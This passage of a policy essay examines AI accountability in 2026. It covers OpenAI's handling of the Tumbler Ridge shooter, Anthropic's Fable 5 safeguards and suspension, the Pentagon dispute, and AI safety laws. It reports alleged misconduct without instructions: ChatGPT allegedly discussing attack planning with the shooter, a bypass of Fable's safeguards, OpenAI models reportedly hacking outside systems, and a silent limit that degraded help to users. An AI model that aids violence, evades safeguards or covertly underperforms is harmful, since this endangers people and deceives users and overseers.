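Police then opened a criminal investigation, and in March the province's chief coroner ordered an inquest that will consider the part AI played, according to JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). The provincial privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents, and in October OpenAI asked a court to review that order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

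Victims' families had filed seven lawsuits in California by September, when school staff and students filed another 30 (Chiang, 2026, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*). British Columbia sued later that month, asserting that one phone call to the police could have prevented the deaths (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). The claimants allege negligence. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the families' cases, arguing that they belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*).

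On 3 December a federal judge ordered the release of most of the chat logs, but not passages about making weapons. OpenAI had cited Canadian privacy law and the police investigation as reasons to keep the logs secret. But the police had not asked for secrecy, and the province opposed it, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

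EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen's Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) describes an amended complaint alleging that OpenAI's investigators recommended telling the police and that the company twice refused. The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT discussed firearms and mass-casualty planning with the shooter on her second account. OpenAI responds that the model declined more than 1,800 prompts and urged professional help in over 500 messages. It denies that its valuation influenced its decision about whether to tell the police. A hearing on dismissal is due on 11 February 2027, and no court has ruled on liability.

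OpenAI's figures support both sides. If ChatGPT refused one person 1,800 times, its safeguards were often working, but OpenAI also had many chances to notice who was asking. If the allegations about the second account are true, OpenAI's own product also helped, and the case is about more than a failure to warn.

### When does knowledge create a duty to warn?

American law is generally reluctant to hold a company responsible for other people's independent actions, as law professor Colin Doyle said about this case in a comment LMU reprints.

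The best-known exception is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient told a psychologist at the university that he intended to kill a young woman, and about two months later he did. California's Supreme Court held that when a therapist knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect that person. This can mean warning the person or calling the police.

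OpenAI can point to real differences from *Tarasoff*. A therapist has met the patient and is trained to judge such threats, and the patient in that case had made clear whom he meant to kill. OpenAI's staff had text from a stranger, and by the company's account, more than 10,000 messages contained no reference to the school or to anyone now suing.

But OpenAI knew much more than a company that expects one user in 100,000 to be a criminal. It had picked out one account, and about a dozen people had discussed what its owner might do. The ban kept ChatGPT from helping her through that account, but it did nothing to protect the people she might shoot, and it left OpenAI unaware of what she did next.

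A company can reasonably set a lower threshold for banning users than for reporting them to the police, because a mistaken report may send armed officers to the user, a more serious harm than losing access to a chatbot. In June 2025, though, OpenAI had few options between the two. It has since let parents link their accounts to their children's and receive an alert in rare cases of acute distress. In April 2026 it was preparing a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact. Both features work only if someone sets them up beforehand, and a person planning violence has little reason to do so.

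The requirement that danger be imminent is the weakest part of the old threshold. It makes sense for a police officer deciding whether to use force, who should wait if waiting is safe. A company deciding whether to pass on information has less reason to wait, because an early warning gives a doctor, a school or a family time to do something gentler than an arrest. In this case they would have had eight months. The company should give more weight to the severity of the threatened harm and the strength of the evidence than to how soon the harm might happen.

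### Privacy and false alarms

OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). OpenAI has more than 900 million weekly users, so that is about one referral for every 4.5 million users. OpenAI wrote that the referrals were disrupting violent plots, but gave no earlier figure for comparison and no count of arrests or mistakes.

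OpenAI reports suspected child abuse material far more often than suspected violent intentions. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for such material in the first half of 2026. Software can identify known images with few errors by checking them against a database of digital fingerprints, but no such database exists for violent intentions.

In one of OpenAI's examples of a referral, a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil allegedly spent two months discussing plans with ChatGPT to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told the Brazilian government. The police held him for 54 days. He went home in August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son, and he may still face a court case. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and complains that OpenAI handed over his messages without ChatGPT's replies.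 The referral may have saved the boy's life, or it may have led the police to detain a man who didn't mean what he wrote. Either way, investigators need the replies to judge whether he or ChatGPT was steering the conversation.

Suppose that OpenAI lowered its threshold and made 10,000 referrals a year, that one in 1,000 of those users would otherwise have attacked somebody, and that the police stopped half of the attacks. The referrals would prevent five attacks and send the police to 9,990 people who would not have attacked anyone. Preventing five attacks might well justify this if the police only had a polite conversation with each person, but not if they detained them all. The right threshold therefore depends on how the police respond to a report, which differs between countries and which OpenAI doesn't control.

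OpenAI has warned that frequent referrals to police could distress a young person if officers turned up unannounced, according to a statement quoted in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by Edelson, a law firm that is suing the company. People with violent or suicidal thoughts may also stop confiding in a chatbot that might report them, and so miss its advice to get help. These are good reasons to send fewer and better reports, but weaker reasons to stay silent about a user whom several employees already feared.

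OpenAI plans to publish a safety report every six months starting in early 2027, but it has not said which figures the reports will include. The number of referrals that turned out to be mistaken would be among the most useful.

### What Claude Fable 5's safeguards cost honest users

Safeguards also affect people nobody suspects of violence. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it added classifiers for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). If a classifier detects such a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user sees a notice. Anthropic's early data showed no such switch in more than 95% of sessions. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, a critique published on release day, called the classifiers quite sensitive and sometimes frustrating, but accepted that Anthropic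 was entitled to use them.

The protest was about a different safeguard. Anthropic's technical report on Fable disclosed that the model would give less effective help with building advanced language models, and that users would not see when this happened. The company did not want to speed up rivals whose safeguards might be weaker. It estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations, so a few users would be heavily affected. If those organisations sent 0.1% of all traffic, Fable would give less effective help on 30% of their requests.

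One advantage of a hidden limit is that people can't easily test ways around it. But hiding the limit is unfair to an honest researcher, who might abandon a good idea because Fable's help with it was poor, without knowing that Anthropic had weakened that help. A researcher who sees a notice can complain or use another model.

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, objected to the aim as well as the secrecy. He argued that if Anthropic wanted to slow down AI that improves itself, it should stop using its own best model for that work and give everyone else access to it. Anthropic did not go that far, and it kept the restriction. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the day after the release, the company announced that flagged requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8 and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff".

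Thompson found the original policy "very illuminating", because it showed that Anthropic was able and willing to alter a model silently to get its way. He also criticised a new rule that Anthropic would keep all Fable data for 30 days, including data from business customers to whom it had promised no retention. Anthropic said it needed the data to detect attempts to get round its safeguards and would not train on it. Monitoring does require some data, but customers who had relied on the earlier promise lost some privacy as a result.

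### The order to suspend Fable

Shortly after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic switched off both models for all customers. Its other models stayed available.

The order cited national security without giving details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. It had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique turned up a few minor, known software flaws, and it argued that other public models could find the same flaws without a bypass. According to Thompson, the technique apparently came to light through Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and runs its models for customers. Senior Anthropic staff went to Washington to clear up what they called a misunderstanding, while White House officials suggested that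 the company was not taking legitimate concerns seriously.

Anthropic argued that the bypass added little risk. That is a good argument if the demonstration showed the worst the technique could do, but a few minor flaws can't establish that it did. The government published no evidence of serious harm, so its case was even harder to assess.

Because Anthropic hosted the model, it could follow the order by cutting off every user at once. No government could have made it do that if it had released the weights, since people could have kept running their own copies. But Anthropic had not planned for a narrower response, so it cut off security teams that were repairing software along with any attackers. A company that expects to need this power should decide beforehand which abilities it can switch off separately and how it will keep serving essential customers.

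### Do safeguards discharge the responsibility?

A usage policy alone prevents little misuse, since a fraudster will accept any terms. A company that also looks for misuse and acts on what it finds has a much better claim to have done its part. A determined criminal may still get through, but that doesn't necessarily mean the company is at fault.

The company has to justify that claim again as it learns more. OpenAI's June 2025 threshold may have been defensible when its staff applied it, but by February 2026 the company itself would have decided differently. Keeping a safeguard that was reasonable at launch can become careless once the company knows how it fails.

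Even a company that was not at fault owes something to the people harmed. It often holds the only full record of what its product did, and without that record they can't find out what happened. OpenAI may have sound legal reasons to contest where the Tumbler Ridge cases are heard or how much a regulator can demand. But it had much less reason to fight to keep all the chat logs from the public when the claimants had asked only for parts to be redacted.

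## Who besides the company should decide?

A developer about to release a model knows more about it than anyone else, collects the revenue, and bears only part of any harm. Suppose a release would earn the company $1 billion, give users another $1 billion in benefits, and cause $3 billion in expected harm, and lawsuits would make the company pay for a tenth of that harm. The company would gain $700 million, while everyone together, including the company, would lose $1 billion. Its executives could honestly believe the release was justified, because people easily come to believe what benefits them financially.

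The conflict can also make a company too cautious. If the expected harm were $1.5 billion and the company had to pay for all of it, it would lose $500 million on a release that left the world $500 million better off, because it does not collect what users gain.

In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (June 2025), Newman, Raman and colleagues argued that private companies must not be the only ones deciding what is "safe enough". They pointed out that Google had set a danger threshold for its own model, judged whether the model had crossed it, and planned the response. Food and drug makers do not have that freedom. Newman and colleagues want governments, universities and civil society to help set the thresholds as well as check them, and they don't count industry groups funded by the developers as independent.

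The comparison with drugs also shows how slow outside control can be. Amodei says a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory pipeline. A regulator that took that long over GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019, would finish in 2026 or early 2027. Amodei also concedes that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions, and officials can have political motives.

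### What each check can do

| Check | See the evidence | Publish it | Delay a release | Forbid a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board or trust | Whatever it knows to ask for | If it chooses | A board can; a trust mostly acts through the directors it picks | Same as for delay |
| Employees | What their own work shows them | By whistleblowing or leaking | By protesting or refusing to work | No |
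| Outside evaluators | What the company shows them | As far as their contract allows | No | No |
| Auditors | The records they need to check controls | Usually just their conclusions | No | No |
| Regulators | What the law entitles them to | Often | In the EU | In the EU |
| Courts | What a lawsuit makes relevant | Usually | By injunction | By injunction, though rarely before any harm |

A company's board is formally the strongest of these checks, but in practice it depends on people who can leave. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, though not over a particular release. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to quit, and within five days OpenAI had agreed to take him back. Three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats. One of the three, Helen Toner, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, which would have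 left it no chance to delay the launch.

Employees showed more power than the directors that week, though many of them owned a stake in the company and so shared its conflict of interest. They are also better at noticing danger than at stopping it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The public didn't learn of the problem until September, after the damage had been done.

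### Project Maven

Employees have sometimes changed a company's decision. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used machine learning to pick out objects in drone footage. When Google's staff learned that the company was helping, more than 3,000 of them signed a letter in April 2018 saying that Google "should not be in the business of war". About a dozen resigned. In June, Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out designing AI for weapons.

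The protest changed what Google did, but the Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, including Palantir. In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge about weapons. Staff who object to a use can usually keep only their own employer out of it, and only while enough of their colleagues join them.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the objection came from Anthropic's leadership. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Department of War (the Pentagon) told Anthropic in autumn 2025 to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

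Anthropic had two different reasons. It thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to run autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. It also thought AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both essential and a danger to national security. Anthropic refused. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

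Two courts then reached opposite results under different statutes. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She added that the department was free to choose another supplier. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold a separate designation made under a broader 2018 law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the legal definition of risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

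The California ruling also remains in effect, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, which was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed several panels that sided with the executive.

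### Should a company restrict a government's lawful uses?

Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that the government's lawyer told the appeals court the military feared Anthropic was demanding "an operational veto". Thayer (2026) similarly complains in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that an essential supplier creates uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. This objection is serious because voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, and a soldier should not learn during an operation that the software's maker disapproves.

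The facts of this case weaken it. Anthropic's limits were contract terms that the department could read beforehand. According to Judge Lin's order, Anthropic had no technological way to enforce them and could not directly see how the department used Claude. It had also offered to help the department move to another supplier. The appeals court answered that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the department can't rely on models "trapped in amber". But every developer trains its models, and according to Lin, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

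A company should be free to refuse a lawful use if it states the limit before the sale and the customer can buy elsewhere. "Lawful" is a low standard for a new technology, because the law permits any use that nobody has yet thought to ban. Anthropic's argument about weapons was stronger than its argument about surveillance, because it concerned what Anthropic's own product could do. Congress should decide how much surveillance to allow, but a company need not take part before it does. Anthropic's refusal would have come much closer to setting national policy if it had been the only possible supplier, but Hegseth himself said he had many others.

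It was fair for Anthropic to lose the contract for refusing, but losing unrelated customers was a punishment that teaches other developers to drop safeguards that officials dislike. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented from the appeals court's ruling, warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label. Anthropic argued similarly when it asked for the rehearing, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

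### What the law now requires

Three American states and the European Union have written some outside checks into law.

| Law | In force | Around release | Afterwards | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework | Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | No |
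| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Publish a safety framework | Have an independent audit every year from 2028 | No |
| EU AI Act, for models with systemic risk | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Notify the European Commission, test the model and reduce its risks | Report serious incidents without undue delay | Yes |

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. It also protects whistleblowers. The fine is up to $1 million per violation, which the smallest company subject to the main duties takes in about every 18 hours. The published framework therefore probably matters more than the fine, because outsiders can hold the company to it.

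New York uses the same revenue figure and fines companies up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The version its legislature passed in 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments removed that ban, which was the only provision in any of the three state laws that could have kept a model off the market. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes Illinois's law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers.

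The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer doesn't need permission to release such a model, but the European Commission can ask it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

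All four laws target very large harms. SB 53, for example, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The harm from a company selling cloned voices to fraudsters would fall far below that threshold.

The federal government has no comparable statute, but it has already stopped a release. In June 2026 it issued a national security order that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 for everyone, and it published neither a standard nor any evidence for the order. The government was also developing a confidential, voluntary process for reviewing frontier models. The *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from policy advocates, urged President Trump to publish the rules. Some test results on weapons should stay secret, but the criteria for a decision can usually be made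 public, which people need in order to tell a careful review from a political favour.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI in general.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Anthropic's Dario Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

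The original text had no dates, but the companies and the administration's task force agreed on some in December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company should have formed its internal team, hired an auditor and announced a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and should "aim" to hold a board committee meeting on compliance.

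So the auditors arrive a month before the standards they are supposed to apply, and they have no deadline for finishing. Each company picks its own auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who audits the auditors. In *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), another auditor calls for rules on the profession, partly so that careless firms can't undercut careful ones. Both writers work for firms that sell such audits and would gain from rules that favoured established firms.

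They are right about the incentive, though. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for other work there. Enron collapsed the next year in an accounting scandal. Congress then introduced two protections that the accord lacks. It created a board to inspect the auditors of listed companies, and it barred those auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit.

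The task force has its own conflict. One of its vice chairs, Emil Michael, wrote the memorandum that justified labelling Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Anthropic is now agreeing on safety deadlines with him while suing his department.

### Should the government have a veto?

The mandatory testing and government veto that Amodei proposed in June 2026 would also let officials reverse a release. Either a public agency or private organisations authorised and inspected by the government could do the testing. Officials could act only on the four dangers the tests covered, with protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Amodei has since called for a compulsory wait before a company uses a much stronger model to build its successor.

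The bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress was more modest. After Politico published it on 16 October, safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, which is hard to reconcile with the essay's proposal that testers be authorised and inspected. Under the essay's proposal, the government could block a model that posed "unacceptable risks", but under the bill it would have to prove an imminent catastrophic risk to a court. The bill would also override some state laws. Anthropic called the wording of that provision "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

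There is a good argument for the court requirement. Anthropic had just spent months fighting a government that Judge Lin found had punished it for its opinions, and officials with unchecked power over releases could do the same to any company. But a court case takes time, and "imminent" is a poor test for a model whose misuse might begin months after release, a flaw shared by OpenAI's old rule for calling the police.

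It might be better to let an agency delay a release for, say, 30 days on its own authority and require a judge's approval for a longer delay. A mistaken or spiteful delay would then set a company back by a month. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first public warning, so a hold of about a month would have been a real check without being ruinous. The agency would still need people who could understand the test results, and such people are scarce and expensive.

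The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. The libertarian magazine Reason, in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026), objected that the bill would cover AI systems already in use. In November, Casar prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

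Giving an agency a veto over each model makes sense if its testers can recognise a dangerous one and a mistake can be corrected. Supporters of a ban doubt one or both of these conditions. If they are right, even a good agency would not be enough. But a ban would also give up whatever the forbidden systems could have done for medicine or science, and it would need a definition of "precursor" that did not cover ordinary software.

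### Do such rules protect the largest companies?

Compliance costs burden small firms most. If tests, audits and lawyers cost $5 million a year, a company with $500 million in annual revenue spends 1% of it on compliance, while one with $10 million spends half. Large developers also have the staff to help write the rules. Anthropic has promised substantial money to promote its own proposals, so competitors have reason to read them carefully.

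California and New York exempt companies below a revenue threshold from the main duties. That protects start-ups from the cost of complying, but a small company's model can be just as useful to a criminal, particularly if the company publishes the weights. Rules based on what a model can do would cover such models, but small developers would again face the cost. Governments could pay for their tests, which would also stop them from choosing a lenient tester.

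The objection is weaker against rules that apply only to the models that are most expensive to train, because a company that can pay for the training can also pay for testing. It is much stronger against a licence that every developer would need, or a veto that officials could use to protect a favoured firm.

### Can competitors agree to slow down?

Companies could avoid some of these problems by agreeing to restrain themselves, but antitrust law limits what they can agree to. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company may delay its own model, as Anthropic did in November, but if it delays because a rival has promised to do the same, customers can argue that the two have agreed to withhold a better product.

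On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The claim looks difficult because the Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that an antitrust complaint based on similar conduct by competitors must also include facts that suggest an agreement. Several executives saying the same thing in public does not by itself amount to an agreement.

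An actual agreement between companies would carry greater legal risk, even if its purpose were safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety and left that judgment to Congress. Informal encouragement from the White House would not help much, since the Court ruled in 1940 that officials' tacit approval does not make a price-fixing scheme legal.

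Some kinds of cooperation carry less antitrust risk than others. Under the accord, the companies will meet regularly to develop safety standards, and courts usually judge common standards by weighing their effects. Warning a rival about a dangerous flaw is safer than agreeing on a launch date. Companies may also lobby together for a law that slows all of them, because the Sherman Act generally does not forbid joint petitions to government.

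Amodei had asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work did not have to wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from regulators. The Chamber represents businesses, some of which buy AI and would be harmed by a slowdown. Still, guidance seems the better first step, because a broad exemption could also protect price-fixing.

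Companies can already request some of that guidance. A business can submit a plan to the Justice Department, which then states whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. Two developers could submit a written plan for a joint pause, specifying the dangerous test result that would start it and the safeguards that would end it. A favourable letter would not stop customers from suing, but a refusal would at least show Congress which part of the law it needs to change.
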